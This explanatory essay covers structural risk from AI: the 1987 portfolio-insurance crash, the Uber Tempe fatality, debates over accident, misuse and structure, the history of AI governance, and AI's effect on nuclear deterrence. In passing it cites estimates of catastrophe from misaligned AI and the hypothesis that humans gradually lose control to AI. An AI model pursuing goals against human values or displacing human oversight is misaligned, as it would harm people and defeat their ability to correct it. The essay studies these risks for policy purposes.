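# Structural risk from AI and the turn to regulating frontier models

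## AI risk and the people who study and regulate it

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from incentives, competition or institutions, and would remain largely unchanged if any one actor behaved differently. It differs from accident risk, which is harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended, and from misuse risk, which is harm from a person using an AI system unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, asked policymakers to consider structure when most discussion dealt with accidents and misuse. Governments have since written their first rules for the most capable AI models, and such rules suit some kinds of risk better than others.

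### An example from finance

The problem is older than modern AI. In the 1980s American pension funds and other large investors bought a product called portfolio insurance. The presidential commission that investigated the 1987 stock market crash, quoted by the economist Robert Shiller, said it let them "participate in a rising market yet protect their portfolio as the market falls". A computer model calculated the best ratio of stocks to cash at each price level, and insurers followed it by selling when prices fell and buying when they rose. They mostly traded stock-index futures, contracts on the future value of a basket of stocks, because these were cheaper to trade than the stocks. Fortune (1987) reported that the assets under such programmes had grown in two years from about $15 billion to perhaps $60 billion, only 2 percent of the value of all stock before the crash.

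On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent, which Bernhardt and Eckblad, in *Stock Market Crash of 1987*, describe as the largest one-day decline in history. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, traces how selling by portfolio insurers could have contributed. As prices fell, the insurers' models prompted them to sell futures, which pushed futures prices down. Other traders profited from the price gap by buying the cheaper futures and selling the underlying stocks, which pushed stock prices down and set off another round of selling. Some institutions anticipated the insurers' sales and sold first. The software worked as its makers intended, and its users wanted only to protect their savings.

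A simplified calculation shows why good intentions did not help. Suppose that each 1 percent fall in prices triggers insurance sales that push prices down by a further *k* percent, and that each further fall triggers more sales in the same proportion. The total fall is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + … percent, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) percent if *k* is below 1. If only one small investor holds the insurance, *k* is practically zero. If enough investors hold it to raise *k* to 0.5, every initial fall doubles. Yet each investor's contribution to *k* is too small to notice, so each has reason to keep the insurance even after understanding the danger.

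The size of the effect in 1987 is disputed. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40 percent of that Monday's futures sales, excluding those by market-makers. The Securities and Exchange Commission identified several ways their selling could have hurt the market. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange found in its own inquiry that they contributed significantly to futures selling but were one source among many. The acting head of the futures regulator said that the trading records did not match the theory of a downward spiral. Carlson concludes that the strategy may have helped create a feedback loop but was not solely to blame. The evidence therefore supports the claim that portfolio insurance raised the risk of a crash and made the fall steeper, but not the stronger claim that it caused the crash.

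In response, exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading for everyone after a large fall. Bernhardt and Eckblad describe New York Stock Exchange rules that set the thresholds at declines of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500 index. The insurers' software worked, so tighter quality standards for it would have done little.

Financial authorities now see a possible parallel in AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Sarah Breeden (2026) urged central banks to adapt before a technological surprise tests financial stability. Computer Weekly reports the fear that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility in an already stressed market. The evidence so far is mixed and comes largely from simulations. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*,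 Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of AI. Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards, coordinated closely but were prone to extreme behaviour resembling a bank run. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and unpredictable. Whether AI agents herd seems to depend on how developers build them, so the lesson of 1987 does not necessarily apply to them.

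### Structure and agency

Social scientists use the terms "agency" and "structure" to distinguish such a crash from an ordinary blunder or fraud. Agency is the capacity of a person or organisation to make choices that change what happens. Structure is the setting in which they choose: the rules, the incentives, who holds which resources, and what everyone else is likely to do.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from accidents and misuse by asking whether changing one agent's behaviour would reduce the danger. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and a criminal without access to a tool cannot misuse it. In many other situations, the risk would stay about the same. A pension fund that cancelled its portfolio insurance in September 1987, for example, would have exposed itself to losses and left the market about as fragile as before. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such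 situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

The test's result is a matter of degree, though. Carlson notes that on the day of the crash the ten largest sellers accounted for half of the futures volume outside market-making, and that one institution sold $1.1 billion of stock in thirteen blocks. If that institution had held back, the day might have gone somewhat differently. The fewer and larger the actors, the harder it is to say that no single one matters, and only a few companies build the most capable AI.

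### General-purpose AI models

Those companies build general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, such as drafting text, writing software and analysing images. Many earlier AI systems did only one job. Developers build these general-purpose models using deep learning. Each model is a network of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between the units. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs vast amounts of text, images or other data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then prepares the model for use through post-training. People rate its answers, or software checks its solutions to mathematical and coding problems, and further training makes the successful kinds of answer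 more likely. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Regulators often gauge the size of a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It is an imperfect proxy for capability, and has become more so because developers now get much of their improvement from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

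A model is one component of a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, filters for harmful content and access to the web. Other businesses can send requests to a developer's model over the internet and build their own products on it, so a bank's customer-service assistant and a student's homework helper may run on the same model. Some developers also publish a model's weights, after which anyone can download and alter the model and nobody can recall it.

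A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose model at or near the state of the art, which could have capabilities dangerous to public safety. Many products are built on a few such models, and a flaw in one model can affect every product that uses it, so the model is an obvious place to attach a legal duty. Such a duty does not directly address the commercial pressure that leads competing banks to adopt the same model in the same year.

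### Existential risk and risk factors

Much of the research on AI governance grew out of concern about existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord defines this as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts his definition. The definition covers human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. Ord estimates a one in ten chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, will cause such a catastrophe over the coming century.

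An existential risk factor is a situation or event that may not itself be an existential risk but makes a catastrophe more likely, or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Most such wars would leave humanity's future intact, but a war could push governments towards nuclear or biological weapons. To use invented numbers, if the chance of existential catastrophe in a century is 2 percent without a great-power war and 10 percent with one, and the chance of war is 25 percent, the overall risk is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 percent. If war causes the difference, preventing it would halve the overall risk, even though a list of existential risks might not include war.

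Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can already contribute to existential risk, without any future breakthrough. In one of their pathways, the mere belief that a rival state is winning an AI race makes international agreements harder, weakens the incentive to take safety precautions and draws money into autonomous weapons. Each of these effects could raise the chance of armed conflict. Another pathway is technology companies' leverage over states. In 2021, for example, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site during a dispute over a proposed media law. These pathways are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how likely each one is. They also set aside ways AI might reduce existential risk, so the net effect remains unclear.

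Risk factors and structural risks overlap, but a risk factor is defined by what it may lead to, and a structural risk by where it comes from. A war can be a risk factor even if a single reckless ruler started it, and a structural harm such as monopoly can fall far short of threatening human survival.

### The field of AI governance

AI governance began to take shape as a research field in about 2016. In a 2017 talk in Boston, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, called for urgent research on how states should handle AI that could destabilise international politics. A small group formed around this work at Oxford. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe counted almost a dozen people in the group. GovAI (2018), the group's annual report, described the field as "in its infancy".

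The group's founding document, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), distinguished AI safety, which covers the technical questions of how developers build AI, from AI governance, which covers the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, defined governance more broadly than law, as the processes by which people make and implement decisions, including norms, policies and institutions.

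The 2018 agenda also listed four sources of catastrophe: lasting totalitarianism, great-power war, superhuman AI misaligned with human values, and a slow erosion of values as competition forces everyone to trade what they care about for power and wealth. Dafoe thought a race between laboratories and countries would also make misaligned AI much more likely, because safety research takes time and money. He described all four dangers as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those responsible.

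By 2023 the literature was so large that a review of it, *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), ran to more than a hundred pages. Maas found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. The review is limited evidence of what the field neglected, because much of the important work was unpublished and Maas estimated that the survey captured at best about 70 percent of the research on many questions.

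A few organisations recur in the history that follows:

- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later became an independent research organisation.
- The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit in San Francisco that does research and advocacy on catastrophic risks from AI.
- The large AI companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build frontier models, and some of their staff also write about how governments should regulate them.
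- The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models. It also houses the secretariat of a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report.
- The European Commission, through its AI Office, oversees the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models.
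- The United States has no single AI regulator. Presidents have acted by executive order, individual states have passed laws, and the Commerce Department has set up a body to test models.

### Key dates, 2017 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Dafoe calls for research on AI strategy |
| August 2018 | Dafoe publishes the field's research agenda |
| February 2019 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose the structural perspective |
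| July 2023 | The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* proposes rules for frontier models |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit and launches its institute |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order; the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* appears |
| August 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
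| February 2026 | The second International AI Safety Report appears |
| August 2026 | The European Commission's power to fine model developers begins |

### Eclipse and return

Two claims about this history need testing. The eclipse claim is that researchers had a structural account of AI risk by 2019, but policymakers then overlooked it. From 2023, the best-known proposals, led by the white paper, made the individual frontier model their unit of regulation (the thing to which a rule attaches duties) and defined the risks as misuse or accident. The return claim is that structural risk came back after 2024 under other names. One is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. Another is power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over political or economic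 decisions.

The claim that frontier model regulation eclipsed structural risk is about relative attention, so a few structural papers from 2023 would not refute it, and one proposal that ignored structure would not prove it. It could also be true of legislation but false of research. To support the claim that structural risk later returned, the later work has to describe harms that would persist even if any one company or government behaved better. Shared vocabulary and citations are weaker evidence.

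## What structural risk means

### The argument about causal chains

By 2019, researchers commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. Misuse included making fake videos for political disruption. In a February 2019 article for the website Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe granted that both categories had prompted useful work but argued that together they missed a great deal.

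They argue that people who treat a harm as an accident or as misuse tend to look at the last step in the chain of causes, either the system that behaved in unintended ways or the person who misused it. Policymakers then focus on the same step by writing ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing culprits. But the chain often goes back much further, to whatever put the engineer or the culprit under pressure, and policymakers who look only at the last step miss earlier chances to intervene.

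These premises are hard to dispute, but they don't show that the early causes in a long chain are the best place to intervene. A lock on a laboratory door works whatever the thief's motive. To favour earlier intervention, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would also need to show, case by case, that the early causes will keep producing harm after someone fixes the last one. They claim only that a structural perspective should complement the other two.

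Looking at any AI risk structurally means asking two questions. The first is how AI might change the conditions under which people make decisions, so that even competent and well-meaning people feel pressure to make harmful or risky choices. The second is how existing conditions affect the way people build and use AI.

### Railways and the First World War

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use Europe's railways in 1914 to illustrate how a technology can change the setting. On one prominent interpretation, the railways helped to bring on the First World War, even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them. Train schedules interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all, and one that waited risked facing an enemy already at the border.

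Historians still argue about whether railway timetables caused the First World War. A. J. P. Taylor claimed that the timetables "imposed" war on Europe's statesmen. Ham recounts this claim in *War by train timetable* but adds that stopping the trains was difficult rather than technically impossible. In a forum published by H-Diplo/ISSF (2017), Trachtenberg questions Taylor's "war by timetable" and contends that the Russians and the French knew what risks they were running. If Trachtenberg is right, one government could have chosen differently and perhaps prevented the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the dispute, but they use the example only to show what a structural cause would look like.

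Their main AI example concerns nuclear weapons. If AI helped a state find its rivals' hidden missiles, those rivals might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. They also suggest that AI could strengthen cyberattack more than cyberdefence, which would push states to break into each other's networks early. Outside security, AI could favour very large companies, make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, or make personal data cheaper to collect and sell. In all these cases, AI could harm society without any system failing or anyone obviously abusing it.

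### Uber's crash in Tempe

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a fatal crash to illustrate how the setting in which an AI system is developed can affect it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Matousek and Bort support part of this account in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, citing employees and internal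 documents. They report that the unit was preparing a demonstration for Khosrowshahi, which staff called "Dara's ride".

At the time, investigators had published only preliminary findings. Fortune (2018) reported these as showing that the sensors had observed Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that Uber had disabled automatic braking. The final report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, came nine months after the Lawfare article and complicates its story. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had two braking systems:

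- Volvo's factory system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber both gave technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands.
- Uber's own software could brake, but its engineers had programmed it to hold back for one second after detecting an emergency that called for hard braking. The delay guarded against false alarms and gave the human operator time to take over.

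The vision system was also at fault. It detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of Herzberg between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path, and it detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

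The 2019 article therefore overstated the role of career pressure in the decision about the brake and understated the technical failure. Its wider point is better supported. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving, so the incompatibility was solvable. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman calling the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions".

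Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that better engineering would not be enough, and that legislatures, agencies and courts had to change the pressures through regulation and liability. No such authority exists between countries. They quoted the American defence official Bob Work, who could imagine the United States adopting autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage in speed.

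### The counterfactual test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would persist if one agent behaved differently. This tests the missing premise that harm would continue after somebody fixed the last link in the causal chain.

Suppose that ten AI firms each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all ten avoid one is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9 percent, so the total risk is 40.1 percent. If one firm closes, the risk falls only to 37.0 percent. If that firm stays open and halves its own chance, the risk is 38.6 percent. But if a new liability law leads every firm to halve its chance to 2.5 percent, the total risk falls to 22.4 percent. In practice, closing one firm might reduce the risk even less, because its customers and engineers would move to its rivals.

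The example also shows three weaknesses in the test. First, the result depends on the number of actors, as the few large sellers of 1987 already showed. With two firms instead of ten, the total risk is 9.75 percent, and closing one nearly halves it to 5 percent, although the competitive pressure on each firm may be as strong as with ten.

A large number of actors can also be enough to produce a positive result. For ten unconnected criminals, each with a 5 percent chance of carrying out an attack, the arithmetic is the same as for the ten firms. Few people would call that risk structural unless a common factor, such as easy access to a weapon, raised all ten criminals' chances. A structural explanation therefore needs a shared cause as well as a risk that remains if any one actor reforms.

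Finally, the answer depends on whether the "one agent" in the test is a person, a firm or a state, so anyone who applies the test has to say which. A more cautious engineer at Uber might have been overruled or fired, so from the engineer's position the risk looks structural. It looks much less structural if the agent is the whole company, since Uber could have tested its cars differently. The NTSB acted on more than one level, telling Uber to complete a safety management system and asking the federal regulator and the state of Arizona to review developers' safety plans.

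### Perspective or category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural perspective as a way to examine any risk, including accidents and misuse. Other writers soon treated structural risk as a third category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists it beside accident and misuse risks, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the counterfactual test to define a class of harms. Dafoe had contributed to this change in his 2019 slides, where he listed eight "structural sources of risk" separately from accidents and misuse. Competitive incentives and unclear responsibility clearly belong on that list, but "highly technical" and "high uncertainty" describe the technology more than anyone's incentives.

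Sam Clarke, a GovAI researcher, and Jess Whittlestone tried to settle what "structural risk" means in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). They had become confused about which risks counted as structural, especially when an apparent accident had a structural cause, such as a developer's incentive to skimp on safety. If structure is a perspective rather than a category, they argue, it makes sense to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures, but not what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, because anyone can examine any risk for structural causes.

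They still found it useful to name two groups of cases, which correspond to the two questions from 2019. "AI risks with structural causes" include the Uber crash and the spread of models that researchers publish to build their reputations and criminals then misuse. "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" include a nuclear war that breaks out because AI has exposed one side's missiles. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse.

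Whether structural risk is treated as a category or a perspective has practical consequences. An organisation can leave a category to somebody else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, states that structural risks are "not a design target" of its list, though it leaves room for transparency rules that would reveal more about them. An auditor who treated structure as a perspective could not set it aside so easily, and would have to ask how a company's release deadlines affect its testing for accidents and misuse. The advantage of a category is that a government can give it a budget and a responsible official. Nobody is responsible for applying a perspective, and busy people can forget to use it. The original article supports Clarke and Whittlestone's reading, but that reading may also have made structure easier to neglect.

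Clarke later turned against the terminology, writing in a comment under the post that it mostly introduced "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". In Clarke's view, things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and the important thing is to keep all three in mind.

### Negligence and the word "accident"

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the older terms, "accident" and "misuse". In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that most existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change", and that neither term describes it. Calling a disaster an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, which absolves developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects something between the two, because most people are somewhat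 selfish and will accept a little existential risk in return for a large personal benefit.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the words have the opposite connotations. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggests that the problem lay in the system and that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Steven Byrnes added that President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had assigned plenty of blame. Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point about rhetoric, but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, and so to overlook the incentives that push developers to be less cautious.

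Later writing offers support for both sides. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as unintentional failures that occur despite developers' good intentions and reasonable safety practices, which is the connotation Krueger feared, and gives the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) also uses *Challenger*, along with Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, but to show how organisations drift towards failure, and it argues that AI developers face the same dynamics. Both accounts of *Challenger* can be true if an accident is any unintended harm, as in the 2016 definition. But if the definition also requires reasonable care, negligent harms are neither accidents nor misuse, and the scheme doesn't cover them.

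The terms "accident" and "misuse" cover only the two ends of a scale of legal terms given in a comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. In descending order, the scale lists intent; oblique intent, where harm is a known side effect; recklessness, where a person knows there is a chance of harm; negligence, where the person should have known; and accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know. The full scale is better for judging one person's conduct, but it cannot explain why many competing firms would all end up reckless at the same time. To explain that, an investigator still has to look at what the firms have in common.

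Safety engineers do this more practically by separating the harm from the hazard, a condition of the system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the same distinction. At Uber, the hazard was a test car with its factory emergency braking turned off and a human backup whose attention was likely to wander. It was present on every uneventful trip, and the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times before Herzberg died. Someone looking for hazards could have found this one before the crash.

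### Attempts at a sharper definition

A few writers have tried to make the concept more exact. The earliest attempt, *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019), came from the London company Cervest within months of the Lawfare article. It defines these risks as those for which no individual can be held accountable. *What we're missing*, a post by Justin on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes an accumulation of events for which no one can be specifically blamed, and uses the harms of petroleum as its example.

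However, blame and the counterfactual test can give different answers. All ten firms in the invented example could be to blame for being reckless, even though closing any one of them would barely matter. Shah's complaint that the word "structural" excuses people is a good objection to a definition based on blame, but it doesn't apply to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, under which a court could still punish all ten firms.

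Schim van der Loeff and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case. An AI platform correctly forecasts that in five years maize yields will fall by 20 percent in a region that grows 10 percent of the world's crop. The loss is only 2 percent of world output. Yet without any mistake by the software, growers might hoard, prices might jump, exporting countries might ban exports as some did in 2008, and a powerful state might seize a neighbour's farmland. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues suggest that the platform share its forecasts only with appropriate recipients and under certain conditions. If that works, changing one actor's behaviour is enough to prevent the harm, so the risk was not structural by the 2019 test. It becomes structural once several companies sell similar forecasts and one company's discretion no longer keeps the news from spreading.

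The most elaborate scheme is by Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, who sorts structural risks by what comes first:

- Antecedent structural causes start with the setting. A developer releases an unsafe model before testing it thoroughly, because a competitor is close behind.
- Antecedent AI system causes start with the technology. Algorithms that select content for social media gradually change what people want to see, and with it their politics.
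- Deleterious feedback loops have no clear start. Companies race, governments invest for fear of falling behind, and the investment speeds up the companies.

The first two classes restate the questions of 2019. Kilian added the loops, which matter because they can turn a small push into a large effect, as portfolio insurance may have done in 1987. Pilditch (2024) describes one such loop in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*. Organisations ask language models for advice on problems so uncertain that nobody can easily tell good advice from bad. Errors go unnoticed, trust grows, oversight weakens, and other organisations copy the practice. Pilditch calls this misuse, meaning unsuitable rather than malicious use. Pilditch's low assessment of the models' abilities dates from 2024, but the loop requires only that people trust the advice more than its accuracy warrants, which can happen with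 a good model too.

Kilian traces all three classes to trust, power and incentives, and proposes an index that would track how fast AI spreads, how deeply companies and armed forces adopt it, what governments do about it and how much people depend on it. Kilian does not calculate the index, which would measure conditions that may lead to harm. The classification also excludes little. For example, it includes the design of a biological weapon with an AI system, a standard case of misuse, under antecedent AI system causes. Kilian admits that the scheme has a "chicken-and-egg problem", and that structural risks can be framed more clearly as a perspective.

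A category that includes both biological terrorism and social media excludes almost nothing. The counterfactual test is narrower, provided that the person applying it names the agent and looks for a shared cause. If *The AI Risk Spectrum* is right that a single missing hyphen in the guidance code destroyed the Mariner 1 spacecraft, the test would exclude that loss, because a more careful programmer would have saved the mission. It would also exclude sabotage by a lone employee. Most disputed cases are mixed, and describing the mixture is more useful than choosing a single label.

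### Five hard cases

The table applies the test, with its shared-cause condition, to cases that do not fit neatly under one heading.

| Case | If one actor behaved differently | If the setting were different | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's 2018 crash | An attentive operator would probably have avoided or softened this collision | Stricter oversight of testing would have lowered the risk from every test car | Accident with structural causes |
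| Railway mobilisation in 1914 | Disputed: one government's restraint might have stopped the escalation | Slower or more flexible timetables would have given every government time to negotiate | Structural if Taylor is right, much less so if Trachtenberg is |
| An accurate crop forecast that sets off hoarding | A sole forecaster could limit the harm by controlling the release; one of several could not | Larger food reserves and limits on export bans would soften the effect of any forecast | Structural once several forecasters compete |
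| Fraud with a model that anyone can download | The arrest of one fraudster leaves the rest; one developer's restraint helps little if others publish similar models | Common rules on publication would reduce access for all fraudsters | Misuse with structural causes |
| Organisations that trust AI advice too much | A cautious organisation protects mainly itself | Independent checks on accuracy would weaken the loop everywhere | Structural |

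## AI and nuclear stability, 2017 to 2020

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural perspective in 2019, they noted that others had already raised this kind of concern, most clearly about nuclear weapons. Specialists in nuclear strategy had been asking whether AI could make nuclear war more likely even if every AI system worked and nobody misused one. The specialists' work remains the most developed early example of structural analysis.

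### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening to retaliate. The threat is credible only if a country has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. If two rivals both have this capability, neither can gain by attacking.

According to the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (International Security, 2017), states protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for instance in reinforced silos, by moving and hiding them, and by building many of them. Because silos cannot move, the United States, Russia and China came to rely on submarines as missiles became more accurate. Russia and China also came to rely on road-mobile launchers.

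Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or escalate in a crisis. It is hard to achieve because its parts conflict. In the RAND Corporation paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) explain that the threat of overwhelming, automatic retaliation is the best protection against a surprise attack. But in a crisis, when governments move their forces to send signals, the same automatic response could turn a misunderstanding into a war.

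### From better sensors to a first strike

The feared chain of events begins with satellites, drones and listening posts, which collect more data than analysts can read. Machine learning could identify a missile launcher in an image, combine the sighting with intercepted signals and help track the launcher as it moves. The state that owns the launcher cannot see how well its rival's software works, and may fear that the rival can find its weapons. It then has reason to scatter its launchers, to let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, or to fire before it loses its weapons. Any of these steps can make war more likely, even if the software works as intended.

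An example with invented numbers shows how better tracking of missile launchers increases the pressure to strike first. Suppose a government expects a loss of 100 if its enemy strikes first, 95 if it strikes first itself, and zero if neither strikes. Striking first has the lower expected loss only if the government thinks an enemy attack is more than 95 percent likely. Now suppose better tracking lets whichever side strikes first destroy many of the other's launchers, reducing the loss from striking first to 60. The threshold drops to 60 percent. Each government also knows that its rival's threshold has dropped, which gives it reason to think an attack is more likely. Horror at starting a nuclear war would raise both thresholds, but better tracking would still lower them.

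Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, describe five things a frightened state might do: rush its own AI into service, build more or newer nuclear weapons, abandon a promise not to use them first, put them on higher alert, or automate their launch. The report concluded a two-year project at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which held workshops in several regions. The project had already produced SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), with the views of 14 Euro-Atlantic experts, and a companion volume on East Asia edited by Saalman (2019). Some workshop participants doubted that AI alone would lead a state to raise its alert level, and found this credible mainly where relations were already collapsing.

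Russia offers some evidence that fear of vulnerability changes behaviour. Geist and Lohn recount that around 2000 Moscow planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Russian leaders then seem to have lost confidence that the mobile missiles would survive an attack, and invested in a new heavy silo missile, the Sarmat. Because an attack would probably destroy the Sarmat's silo, Russia might have to launch the missile while enemy missiles were still in the air. Russia also developed Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to get past American defences. But Russian leaders were reacting to American missile defences and precision weapons in general, so the episode is better evidence of the effects of fear than of the effects of AI.

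Nuclear rivalry only partly passes the 2019 test of whether the risk would persist if one actor behaved differently. There are only nine nuclear-armed states, so restraint by the strongest would matter far more than restraint by one pension fund did in 1987. But rivals might not believe in that restraint. Lieber and Press expect the United States to keep improving its sensors and precision weapons whatever its nuclear policy, because its conventional forces depend on them. A weaker state has even less power to remove the danger by itself.

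### Could an attacker find every weapon?

Lieber and Press used geospatial analysis and unclassified models to estimate how well a disarming attack would work. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. Firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 standing in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. If warheads fail independently, two per silo would have left about two standing in 2017, with a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. Three per silo would have raised that chance to 82 percent.

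Those gains came from better navigation and guidance. AI matters more for the harder task of finding weapons that move. In the 1991 Gulf War the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing have since made hiding more difficult, though not impossible. They conclude that further cuts in nuclear arsenals could be destabilising, because an attacker would have fewer targets to destroy.

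RAND had put the same problem to AI researchers and nuclear specialists at three workshops in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants. Geist and Lohn sorted participants' opinions about the years to 2040 into three camps. "Complacents" thought the task too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought AI could upset the nuclear balance, even if it only seemed to work. "Subversionists" expected enemies to trick the AI. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could track launchers. Another, which included a prominent machine learning researcher, replied that the launchers' owners could fool the software with manipulated inputs. Being able to fool it might restore a state's confidence in its forces, but an attacker who expected to fool an early-warning system might be tempted to strike.

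A RAND model of the hunt for mobile launchers gives firmer evidence than these opinions. Even if an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is, it can move while the weapon is in flight. At 60 kilometres an hour over open ground, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres after ten minutes, and the circle would be nine times as large after thirty. In the model, an attacker needed three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight time to cover one launcher, but only one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might be enough. Finding launchers with AI is therefore not sufficient by itself, since the attacker must also station weapons near them. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons at a distance, which would change the situation for both sides without regulating software.

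*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) raised the most detailed objections. It points out that Lieber and Press assumed the attacker's sensors would work and the victim would not interfere with them, which fits a surprise attack better than a war already under way. An attacker that missed a single weapon could lose a city, and even a small chance of that might deter it.

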